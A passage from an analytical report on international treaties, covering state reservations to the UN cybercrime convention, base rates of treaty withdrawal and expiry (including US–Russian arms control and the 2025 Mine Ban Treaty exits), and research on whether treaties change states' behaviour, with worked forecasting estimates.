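| Qatar | Article 14, child sexual abuse material | Excluded | Only narrowing |
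| Qatar | Article 15, grooming of children | Excluded | Only narrowing |
| Qatar | Article 16, intimate images shared without consent | Excluded | Only narrowing |

States routinely refuse court jurisdiction. Article 63(2) would let one party take another to arbitration and, if they could not agree on how to organise it within six months, to the International Court of Justice. Article 63(3) lets any state opt out of this when it joins. Opting out leaves the rules on cybercrime intact, but it matters when a dispute arises. The United States made a similar reservation to the Genocide Convention, which led the court to dismiss Yugoslavia's 1999 case against it over the NATO bombing in the same year.

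Azerbaijan's other reservations use options written into the convention, which lets a party require dishonest intent for illegal access, or serious harm for damage to data. Another state could put the same requirements in its criminal code and never appear on a list of reserving states. Counting reservations would make Azerbaijan look less committed than that state, even though their laws were the same.

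Only Qatar's first reservation removes whole obligations. The convention lets a party narrow the three offences, for example by limiting Article 14 to material that shows a real child or by requiring intent to cause harm under Article 16, but none of the three articles provides for excluding an offence. Qatar says it made the reservation because the articles contradict Islamic Sharia, national legislation and the country's social and cultural values.

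The reservation means that other parties cannot use this convention to require Qatar to include the three offences in its law, but the conduct may still be illegal there. Article 16, for instance, covers only images shared without consent, and Qatar may object to the implication that sharing them with consent is acceptable. Qatar has also been party since 2001 to a separate UN protocol that requires states to criminalise child pornography.

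Viet Nam made only the routine reservation about disputes, but one of its declarations could have a larger effect. Viet Nam declared that it will implement the convention in line with its constitution and laws, "on the basis of bilateral or multilateral cooperative agreements" and reciprocity. This may only describe how Viet Nam normally handles requests, in which case it changes little. But if it means Viet Nam will help only states with which it has a separate agreement, it works as a reservation to the duty to cooperate. The first contested request for evidence will show which reading is right.

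Counting individual obligations gives a better picture than the rate of 100 per cent. Articles 7 to 16 define ten offences, so the three states have 30 duties to criminalise between them. Qatar excluded three, Azerbaijan narrowed three and the other 24 are unchanged. By contrast, almost nothing remains of the three states' duty to submit to compulsory dispute settlement. A forecaster estimating P(B | F, K), the chance that the main obligations still bind the key states, must first decide which obligations are the main ones.

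No state had objected to any of these reservations by 30 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. That can't yet be read as acceptance, because the UN circulated its notice of Qatar's reservations on 12 February 2026 and the usual twelve months for objections had not ended by early December. The Vienna Convention also lets a state that joins later object up to the day it consents to be bound, so the more than 90 signatories that haven't ratified can still object.

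### Whether reservations help or hurt a treaty

The International Court of Justice gave the classic argument for allowing reservations in its 1951 advisory opinion on the Genocide Convention. Until then, the usual rule had been that a reservation needed the consent of every other party. The court reasoned that the drafting states had wanted as many members as possible, and that shutting a state out completely over a minor reservation would defeat that aim. Allowing reservations lets a government that objects to one article accept the rest. It may also drop its reservation later, which is easier than starting a new ratification.

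The argument against reservations is strongest for treaties whose obligations are not exchanges between states. If one party reserves the right to keep a tariff, the others can keep theirs against it, which discourages the reservation. Nothing similar discourages Qatar's exclusion of offences against children, because no other government would retaliate by legalising those offences. Broad reservations can also make a treaty look more widely accepted than it is. A state that accepts a human rights treaty only as far as its domestic law allows has promised very little, but it is still counted as a party.

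Suppose allowing reservations would raise a treaty's weighted coverage from 50 to 70 per cent. Effective coverage would increase only if members kept, on average, more than 71 per cent (50/70) of the obligations, weighted by importance. It would be 56 per cent if they kept 80 per cent of them, but 42 per cent if they kept 60 per cent. The average must include states that would have joined anyway but exclude some obligations because reservations are allowed.

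The hardest number to estimate is how many members a treaty gains by letting states exclude obligations, because nobody can observe whether Qatar would have joined without its exclusions. Drafters would probably do better to allow reservations to secondary clauses and forbid them for the obligations that give the treaty its purpose. Article 11 of the cybercrime convention does this on a small scale by letting a party opt out of the rules on hacking tools but not the ban on selling stolen passwords. Declarations can have a similar effect. The Council of Europe's AI convention lets each party choose by declaration how to apply its rules to private companies.

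## How often states leave and treaties lapse

Withdrawal ends all of a state's obligations under a treaty, whereas a reservation excludes some of them from the start. An expiry date ends the treaty for every party at once. Withdrawal and expiry both lower P(B | F, K), the chance that the main obligations still bind the key states.

### The general rate

The exit rate of 0.8 per cent from Schmidt (572 exits against 74,255 ratifications) covers 66 years, whereas a forecaster usually needs the chance of an exit in the next year or the next five. The yearly hazard is

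h = exits / party-years

where a party-year is one state's membership of one treaty for one year. The number of ratifications doesn't give the number of party-years, so the forecaster has to assume an average length of membership. If states had ratified at an even pace from 1945 to 2010, the average membership would have lasted 33 years by the end. But the number of states grew and ratifications became more frequent, so 25 years is a more realistic guess. It gives 1.86 million party-years and a hazard of 0.03 per cent, or three exits a year for every 10,000 memberships. An average of 15 years would raise the hazard to 0.05 per cent, and 33 years would lower it to 0.02. On any of these assumptions, the chance that a particular member leaves within ten years is at most about half a per cent.

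The chance that a treaty loses at least one member is higher than the chance that a particular member leaves. About 9 per cent of Schmidt's treaties lost a member, which is 0.3 per cent a year if the average treaty had existed for 30 years. Multiplying one member's annual chance of leaving by 29, the average number of ratifications, would give 0.9 per cent a year. That is too high because exits cluster in a few treaties. For the same reason, this method understates the chance that a treaty loses several members together.

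### Why the counts differ

Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, with one every ten days on average since 1975. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* (2022), a University of Washington dissertation, found more than 4,800 between 1919 and 2019.

| Count | Period | Exits | Ratifications | Exits per 100 ratifications | Treaties that lost a member |
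|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, unilateral exits | 1945–2010 | 572 | 74,255 | 0.8 | 222 of 2,579 (8.6%) |
| Schmidt, all withdrawals | 1945–2010 | 1,430 | 74,255 | 1.9 | – |
| Helfer | 1945–2004 | 1,547 | 32,021 | 4.8 | 191 of 5,416 (3.5%) |
| Bang-Jensen | 1919–2019 | over 4,800 | – | – | – |

Schmidt's count of 572 leaves out exits that states coordinated, such as the collective end of the Warsaw Pact in 1991. Helfer includes every withdrawal, even those that happen automatically when a state ratifies a newer version of the same treaty, as with some ILO conventions. Helfer's count of exits is therefore best compared with Schmidt's broader count of 1,430, which it nearly matches. Their ratification counts differ by 42,000. Helfer's period is only six years shorter, which can't explain a gap that large, but a narrower definition of ratification, such as one that leaves out accessions,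 might.

The order reverses for the share of treaties that lost a member, because Helfer divides by all multilateral agreements concluded after 1945, while Schmidt includes only those with at least one recorded ratification. Many of Helfer's treaties were also recent. Of the 265 concluded between 1945 and 1949, 37 had lost a member by the end of 2004. That is 14 per cent over roughly 57 years, or just under 0.3 per cent a year, which matches the estimate from Schmidt's data.

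Bang-Jensen's total is larger partly because it covers a century. It also draws on all publicly registered treaties, which may include bilateral ones. Helfer excluded bilateral treaties and remarked that exits from them are much more numerous. The 4,800 can't be turned into a rate without a matching count of ratifications.

Her findings about who leaves are more useful. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all keen supporters of international cooperation, are among the most frequent leavers, even relative to the number of treaties they belong to. Some exits were from early ILO conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting women, and states with strong women's rights were more likely to leave. Helfer likewise describes "housekeeping" withdrawals, in which a foreign ministry withdraws from treaties that no longer serve a purpose. A forecaster interested in a treaty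 that still serves a purpose should therefore start from Schmidt's count of 572, although it too includes some trivial exits.

### Why the average misleads for rivals

Schmidt's first exits can be divided by field. Some treaties fall into more than one.

| Field | Treaties | First exits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 244 | 9 | 4% |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 9% |
| Economic | 1,049 | 121 | 12% |
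| Human rights | 396 | 77 | 19% |

Security treaties appear to have the lowest exit rate of the four types, and Bang-Jensen also finds that states leave them less often than economic, labour or environmental treaties. But Schmidt's data exclude bilateral treaties, so they omit most of the nuclear agreements made by the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), which were between those two countries alone. The data also count withdrawals but not expiries, so a treaty that ended on schedule does not raise the exit rate.

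Even within a multilateral treaty, the average exit rate mostly reflects members with little reason to leave. In its first fifty years the NPT lost one member in roughly 7,500 party-years, an annual exit rate of about 0.01 per cent. That member was North Korea, which announced its exit in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Because the treaty was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, this exit mattered more than the continued membership of a hundred states that had never wanted them.

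### American and Russian arms control

Six agreements between Washington and Moscow that limited nuclear weapons or missile defences have entered into force, and all six have ended. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021) describes the terms of several. The table uses the generally published dates, as does the discussion of individual exits below except where another source is named.

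| Agreement | In force | Ended | How it ended | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 3 Oct 1972 | 3 Oct 1977 | Expired | 5.0 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 3 Oct 1972 | 13 Jun 2002 | US withdrawal | 29.7 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1 Jun 1988 | 2 Aug 2019 | US withdrawal | 31.2 |
| START I | 5 Dec 1994 | 5 Dec 2009 | Expired | 15.0 |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 1 Jun 2003 | 5 Feb 2011 | Replaced by New START | 7.7 |
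| New START | 5 Feb 2011 | 5 Feb 2026 | Expired | 15.0 |

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to survive a nuclear war. It let a party leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Helfer observes that most arms control treaties set such a condition but let the departing state decide whether it is met. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice on 13 December 2001, because he wanted to build defences against states such as North Korea. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared itself free of START II, a treaty on long-range weapons that had never entered into force.

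The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, and the treaty ended six months later. American officials also complained that China, which had many such missiles, had never joined.

The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States gave notice on 22 May 2020 and left on 22 November. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would also leave, and did so on 18 December. The treaty remains in force among the other parties, most of them NATO allies, but it no longer covers flights over Russia and the United States, which mattered most.

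New START expired on 5 February 2026 without either side withdrawing. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (NTD, *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*, 2026). In February 2021 the two governments used the only extension the treaty allowed, which was for five years. In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep observing the numerical limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he gave no formal reply before the treaty expired. *New START nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* (Faulconbridge and Trevelyan, 2026) reports that he wanted a better deal that included China. China refused, pointing out that it has an estimated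 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each.

### A separate rate for major powers

The six agreements were in force for a total of 103.5 years, or 207 party-years. There were two withdrawals in that time, a hazard of about 1 per cent per party-year, which is roughly 30 times the general rate. Because either party can end a bilateral treaty by leaving, the hazard per treaty is twice as high, at 1.9 per cent a year. That implies an 18 per cent chance of withdrawal over ten years, but with only two withdrawals the 95 per cent interval runs from 2 to 50 per cent.

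Two multilateral treaties add a little evidence. The United States and Russia had two exits in 39 party-years under Open Skies. They had one in about 65 party-years under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which Russia left in November 2023. With these treaties included, the pooled hazard for the two powers is five exits in 311 party-years, or 1.6 per cent a year.

This rate does not apply to every treaty that great powers join. The United States, Russia and China have together spent about 380 party-years in the NPT and the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and none of them has left. When an event has never happened in n trials, 3/n is a rough upper limit for its rate at 95 per cent confidence, which here gives 0.8 per cent a year. The NPT lets these three states keep their nuclear weapons, and the other two conventions ban weapons they had publicly agreed to give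 up. The treaties they left restrained forces or surveillance they considered useful against a rival. A treaty limiting a military technology that governments are still competing to develop belongs with the treaties they left.

Expiry needs separate treatment because the treaty sets the date and the uncertainty is about renewal. Treaties in the table reached an expiry date four times: SALT I in 1977, START I in 2009, and New START in 2021 and 2026. The two sides extended the treaty only in 2021. In the other three cases, they let it lapse without a successor in force. However, both sides said in 1977 that they would keep to the SALT I limits for the time being, and New START took effect 14 months after START I ended. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of renewal at the next such date is 33 per cent (95 per cent interval 5 to 72).

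A replacement for New START looks unlikely soon. On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Their joint statement contains no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The article also notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. But Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

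New START took about 21 months from the start of formal talks to entry into force. For a successor to be in force by the end of 2028, the two governments would have to begin talks almost immediately and negotiate nearly as fast. The chance of a successor being in force by then seems to be about 5 per cent.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

For 26 years no state left the Mine Ban Treaty. Then, between 27 June and 20 August 2025, five gave notice of withdrawal, all citing the threat from Russia. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, recorded that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be parties on 27 December and that Finland was due to follow on 10 January 2026. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, which ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian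 information service, described as unprecedented.

The treaty had 166 parties before the withdrawals. At the general exit rate of 0.03 per cent a year, a forecaster would have expected one exit every twenty years. If exits were independent, the chance of five in a single year would have been less than one in 100 million. But the five states left for a shared reason. They were among the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia, and of those six only Norway stayed. None of the other 160 parties left. A forecaster would have learned far more by asking which members faced the same danger than by refining the global average.

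The withdrawals also came with plenty of warning. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving in March 2025, and Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. The states then gave notice of withdrawal, which took effect after six months. Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to produce landmines, so the exits are more than a legal formality.

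Counts of withdrawals leave out Ukraine. The treaty doesn't let a state leave during an armed conflict, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The other parties replied in December that the treaty does not permit suspension. Ukraine is still formally a party with all its obligations, but its government does not accept that they apply during the war. A forecaster who measures P(B) from the depositary's list would count Ukraine as a success.

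### Kyoto and Paris

Canada gave notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on 15 December 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. It left a year later, 16 days before the first period of emission targets ended. Japan, New Zealand and Russia remained parties but took no targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. Counting only withdrawals therefore misses three of the four states that no longer had a target. The amendment containing the second set of targets entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

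A country must wait three years after the Paris Agreement takes effect for it before giving notice of withdrawal, and another year before leaving. President Trump announced the American exit in June 2017 but could not give notice until 4 November 2019. The exit took effect a year later, the day after he lost the 2020 election. President Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021. The three-year wait had already passed when Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026.

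The clause therefore delayed the first exit by 41 months and the second by only 12. Both exits came under the same president. For this treaty, the party that controls the White House predicts American membership better than any historical rate of withdrawal. Heinkelmann-Wild, in *ExitUS Dataset*, cautions against treating American exits as a recent development. He lists more than 160 cases since 1945 in which the United States withdrew support from an agreement or organisation, about two a year, including some under presidents who did not prefer to act alone.

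Helfer describes a trade-off for drafters who want to prevent such exits. Easy exit persuades more states to join and may let them accept deeper obligations, since they can leave if the treaty turns out badly. But it also gives parties less reason to invest in a treaty that others may soon abandon. Bang-Jensen finds that precise rules and delegating authority to outside bodies make exit more likely, so some of the features that make a treaty demanding may also shorten a state's membership.

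### What an exit does to later cooperation

Schmidt tested whether a state that leaves one treaty loses cooperation in others. For each of the 222 first exits, he compared the treaty's other parties with similar states that had never joined it. He counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties each state newly ratified per year, before and after the exit. In this difference-in-differences design, any extra change among the treaty's parties is the effect of the exit, provided that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. To make that assumption more plausible, he matched the groups on their trade and treaty ties with the departing state over the previous four years.

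Over the seven years after an exit, the other parties ratified 7.9 per cent fewer such treaties than the comparison group. The gap was 5.3 per cent after one year and 9.8 per cent after four. Schmidt calculates that the 25 remaining members of a typical treaty would have deposited 368 ratifications in those seven years but deposited 339 instead. The difference is about one ratification per member, which is a real but small loss for a government with strong reasons to leave.

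States outside the treaty did not change their behaviour, which is evidence against the idea that an exit ruins a country's reputation everywhere. The effect among members was larger for prominent exits. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields, but only nine of the cases were first exits from security treaties, too few to conclude much about them separately. Matching also cannot remove every difference between the groups. Treaty members may have cared more about the treaty's subject than outsiders did, and so been readier to react.

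*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) examined 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found that, on average, withdrawals did not raise the risk of an organisation's death. The study counted an organisation as dead if it had fewer than three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its headquarters. Even the departure of several members had no strong association with death, but the exit of a founding member did raise the risk. The exit of an economically powerful member was associated with survival, apparently because the organisation reformed, the remaining members united behind it or the powerful state came back.

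Withdrawals can still spread from state to state even when the treaty or organisation survives. The same two researchers report from their earlier work that this contagion is among the main drivers of withdrawal from organisations, along with a widening gap between one member's preferences and those of the rest. Russia's departure from Open Skies and the five exits from the Mine Ban Treaty fit both explanations, since the states were reacting to one another and to the same conflict.

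These results for organisations carry over only partly to treaties. A bilateral treaty ends when either state leaves, while a large one can remain legally in force after losing the states that gave it a purpose, as Open Skies has. Weighted coverage therefore measures the damage from exits better than survival does.

An exit may also be temporary. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950 and returned within a few years, and Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002. Helfer also describes how the United States gave notice that it would leave a treaty on airline liability, then took the notice back after winning the changes it wanted. Whether a state will give notice, whether it will leave, and whether it will be a party ten years later are therefore separate questions.

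## How to tell whether a treaty changed behaviour

The last factor in the chain, P(E | F, K, B, C), is the probability that the treaty caused its members' compliance. It is the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe what the same governments would have done without the treaty. Governments tend to join treaties whose rules they already meant to follow, which researchers call selection, and negotiators tend to write rules that most governments can easily meet.

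### A treaty with 90 per cent compliance

Suppose 100 states join a treaty, and ten years later 90 of them follow its main rule. If 85 would have followed it without the treaty, the treaty changed the behaviour of five states, and its effect is five percentage points.

A researcher can see the 90 but not the 85. The available data look like this:

| Group | Followed the rule before the treaty | Followed it ten years later |
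|---|---|---|
| Members | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Non-members | 30 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Comparing members with non-members after ten years gives a difference of 50 points, which has two parts:

90 − 40 = (90 − 85) + (85 − 40)

The treaty's effect is only the five points in the first bracket. The other 45 come from selection, because the states that joined were much more likely to follow the rule anyway. Comparing members before and after gives 20 points, which includes 15 points of improvement that would have happened without the treaty. A difference-in-differences estimate, the design Schmidt used for treaty exits, subtracts the non-members' improvement and gives 10 points. That is still twice the true effect, because members were improving faster than non-members for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

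Only 15 of the 100 members would have broken the rule without the treaty, so a five-point rise in compliance means the treaty changed the behaviour of a third of them. A treaty can't raise compliance by more than the share of members that would otherwise have broken its rules. A forecaster can estimate this limit by counting the key states that already do what the treaty requires.

### The managerial and enforcement schools

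Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave an optimistic reading of high compliance in their 1993 article *On Compliance*, arguing that states generally tend to comply. Officials follow rules by default because reconsidering every obligation takes a lot of work, and the rules usually suit their governments, which helped write them. Most governments also feel some duty to keep their promises. When states do break a treaty, Chayes and Chayes mostly blamed vague wording, too little money or skilled staff, or too little time to adjust. They thought sanctions were rarely worth the effort and preferred reporting, technical help and procedures for settling disputes. Their approach became known as the managerial school.

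The best-known reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They agreed that compliance is generally good and that states have achieved it with little enforcement, but denied that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They argued that compliance is often high because states write treaties with little depth, which require little more than the states would have done anyway. This is the enforcement school's central argument.

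A simple inequality shows why depth matters. A state that cares only about its own gains will comply if

g < p × L

where g is what it would gain by cheating, p is the chance that others detect and punish it, and L is what the punishment would cost. Suppose p is 20 per cent and L is 10, so that the expected punishment is 2. A shallow treaty, with a gain from cheating of 1, gets full compliance. A deeper one, with a gain of 5, gets none unless the punishment becomes more than twice as likely or as costly. A long record of good compliance with shallow treaties therefore can't show that a deep one would do as well with the same weak enforcement.

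The enforcement argument also has a weakness, because it makes it tempting to call any well-kept treaty shallow after the fact. Countries mostly complied with the Montreal Protocol even though it was not shallow, but its trade restrictions mean it fits the enforcement school at least as well as the managerial one. The point about selection is the more useful part of the reply for a forecaster, because it holds even if no government ever intends to cheat.

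### Whether treaties constrain or screen

The next dispute, over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, was about whether statistics could separate a treaty's effect from selection. A country that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. Countries could delay accepting it indefinitely, so researchers could compare those that had accepted with those that hadn't.

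Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that countries that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were less likely to restrict payments, even after she accounted for their economic conditions. She read this as evidence that the legal commitment constrained them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, that the commitment mostly screened out countries that weren't already prepared to comply, because the IMF had encouraged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting the article. When von Stein modelled the decision to accept together with later behaviour, most of the apparent effect disappeared.

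Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year by matching countries that had accepted the article with similar countries that hadn't, and they still found an effect. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers have measured, so it misses a government's private intention to liberalise. A selection model is designed to allow for such hidden differences, but its results depend on assumptions about how they are distributed, which the data can't fully check. Neither side disputed that selection matters, but the exchange did not settle how much of the effect remains after accounting for it.

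Screening is still useful to other governments. If only states that intend to comply will ratify, then ratification is good evidence of how a state will behave. That gives a forecaster reason to raise P(C), but not P(E).

### What 224 studies found

The broadest attempt to measure treaties' effects is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published in 2022. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman describes a ten-year project in which the team searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative studies of these effects. Poirier told Nautilus that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. Those 82 covered 53 treaties.

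*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results for policymakers. Treaties on trade and finance had a statistically significant positive effect. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect, and some were associated with harm. The worst performer was the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the pooled studies linked to more child labour and worse human rights practices, but the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

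The team also tested four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for transparency, oversight and complaints made no detectable difference. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results, as the enforcement school would predict.

That finding rests on very few treaties. CTV News reported how many of the 53 had an enforcement mechanism:

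| Field | Treaties | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement comes from two environmental treaties. Anything else those two had in common, such as a cheap technical solution or rich members, could explain their better results. The 28 human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties provide no evidence about what enforcement would do in those fields.

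Two other patterns are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Smaller negotiating forums seemed to do better than larger ones, and treaties from economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization did better than those from UN agencies. But economic bodies mostly negotiate economic treaties, so their advantage may be the trade and finance result again. The studies also found larger effects around signature than at ratification or entry into force. Hoffman's team takes this as a sign that negotiation and social pressure matter more than legal obligation. Governments may instead sign when they are already changing course, which would be selection. Or they may change policy early to get the treaty ratified. *Before ratification* argues that a state can win over important domestic groups in its partner country by changing policy early, and that studies that measure effects from ratification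 onward therefore understate what treaties do.

### How much to trust the pooled results

To pool results as different as trade flows and torture, the team converted each one to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A standard error measures how uncertain an estimate is, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The same effect therefore has twice the Z-statistic in a study with four times as many independent observations. So a Z-statistic indicates how confident researchers can be that an effect exists, but it is a poor measure of the effect's size.

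The review's original plan would have avoided this problem. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) proposed dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the outcome, which does not shrink as the sample grows. On that scale, 0.2 is usually considered a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The Z-statistics in the published review don't show whether an effect is small or large, and a forecaster can't convert them into percentage points of compliance.

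The underlying studies of human rights treaties have problems too. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* describes two studies of the Convention against Torture. One found that states were less likely to torture a year after signing, and the other found that signatories were more likely to. *Drivers of Compliance with International Human Rights Treaties*, a review on the British government's website, calls the methods in this field controversial. It notes that case studies, which can follow how local activists use a treaty, tend to be more positive.

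Monitors may also have become stricter over time. The political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that organisations such as Amnesty International now look harder for abuses and count more acts as abuse, which can hide real improvement after a treaty. Studies that correct for this have found better human rights after ratification. But Chilton and Posner reply in *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) that these results may come from long-term trends that began for other reasons, which is the error in the before-and-after comparison above.

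Even the evidence that trade treaties work is less settled than a pooled average suggests. Andrew Rose reported in 2004 that members of the World Trade Organization and its predecessor did not clearly trade more than other countries, and economists have since published results on both sides.

The largest problem is interpreting a null result, meaning one with no statistically significant effect. In the example with a true effect of five points, suppose a researcher found a perfect comparison group of 100 states, of which 85 follow the rule. The estimated effect would be five points with a 95 per cent interval of about −4 to 14, which includes zero. Such a study would find a significant positive effect only 19 per cent of the time. To raise that chance, called the study's power, to 80 per cent, the researcher would need nearly 700 states in each group, but the world has only about 200 in total.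 Using several years of data per state helps, though less than adding the same number of observations from separate states would, because a state's behaviour this year is much like its behaviour last year.

So the review is good evidence against large, reliable effects outside trade and finance, but much weaker evidence against small ones. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of these treaties have either not worked or not been studied rigorously enough, which is a much weaker claim than the title of their summary makes.

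Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater's view that most environmental treaties have not been effective. They may be right, but a growing problem doesn't prove that a treaty failed, because pollution can grow more slowly under a treaty than it would have otherwise.

### The tobacco convention

Studying one treaty over a long period avoids some of these problems. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) examined whether cigarette consumption fell faster after governments adopted the convention in 2003. It used data on consumption per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which account for over 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption.

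They mainly used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend and tests for a break at the treaty's date. The team worked with the yearly change in consumption because consumption was already falling. A negative number in the next table means consumption fell faster than the earlier trend implied, and a positive number means it fell more slowly or rose. The brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

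| Countries | Immediate shift (cigarettes per adult per year) | Further shift each year |
|---|---|---|
| All 71 | 24.1 (−1.0 to 49.1) | 1.7 (−3.2 to 6.7) |
| High-income | −22.7 (−67.2 to 21.8) | 0.3 (−3.7 to 4.4) |
| Low- and middle-income | 32.0 (1.9 to 62.1) | 1.5 (−5.6 to 8.5) |
| Europe | −19.3 (−96.9 to 58.4) | −8.7 (−14.8 to −2.7) |
| Asia | 36.2 (11.5 to 60.9) | 1.3 (−2.8 to 5.3) |

Globally, neither shift was statistically significant, and the immediate one was in the opposite direction to what the convention intended. Moving the break to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the convention became binding in each country did not change this.

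This was a demanding test because it assumed that the decline in smoking, which had been getting steeper by about 1.7 cigarettes per adult every year, would keep steepening at that rate. If the old trend had continued to 2013, consumption would have fallen by nearly 50 cigarettes per adult in that year alone. If smoking gets harder to reduce once the people who can quit more easily have done so, the convention could have helped even though smoking didn't fall faster than that trend.

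The team's other method doesn't need that assumption. They predicted each country's consumption from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that held before 2003. By 2008 the average adult worldwide was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted. Only a gap of more than 364 would have been significant at the 95 per cent level, so a real reduction of 300 cigarettes, or 15 packs, per adult could have gone undetected.

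According to the same model, by 2013 adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than predicted, and those in low- and middle-income countries over 500 more. The high-income figure needs caution, because the shifts in the table add up to only about 200 fewer cigarettes after ten years. The researchers suggest several explanations, including rising incomes in poorer countries and the European Union's tobacco rules for new members. They also suggest that companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. If so, the convention would have changed behaviour in both groups of countries, and the changes would have partly cancelled out in the world total.

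Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) used a similar design and reached a more favourable result. In *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, they compared trends before and after ratification in 170 countries and found that smoking fell. They counted smokers instead of cigarettes, and looked at people under 25, who are most likely to start, and people aged 45 to 59, who are most likely to quit. A treaty's effect should be easiest to find in those groups. They also left out China, the largest cigarette market, although excluding it did not change the global result in the 2019 study.

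The convention's effect on government policy is clearer. Hiilamo and Glantz (2021) found in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* that countries that ratified earlier were more likely to have smoking bans and picture warnings on packs, after allowing for income and their earlier policies. A treaty is more likely to produce new laws than a better final outcome, so a forecaster should decide in advance whether "effect" means new laws, changed conduct or a better final outcome.

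### A range for forecasts

None of this research gives the share of treaties that work, so a forecaster has to start from a judgement and adjust it. The table shows how far a null result should lower the probability that, within ten years, a treaty changes the conduct it regulates by at least five percentage points. The calculation assumes that a study of a treaty with no effect would wrongly find a significant benefit 2.5 per cent of the time.

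| Probability before the study | After a null result, power 19% | After a null result, power 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 6% |
| 40% | 36% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 24% |

Forty per cent is a fair starting point for a treaty outside trade and finance. It allows for the clear policy changes under the tobacco convention, but also for how often states write shallow treaties. The existing studies fall between the two columns in quality, which suggests a range of roughly 10 to 35 per cent, with a central estimate of 20. For a treaty with sanctions that its members would probably use, 20 to 50 per cent seems reasonable, with a central estimate of 35. The increase is modest because the statistical evidence for enforcement comes from only two treaties, though the enforcement school's reasoning also supports it. If nearly all the key states already follow the rule, the treaty can have little effect,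 and the bottom of either range is the better choice.

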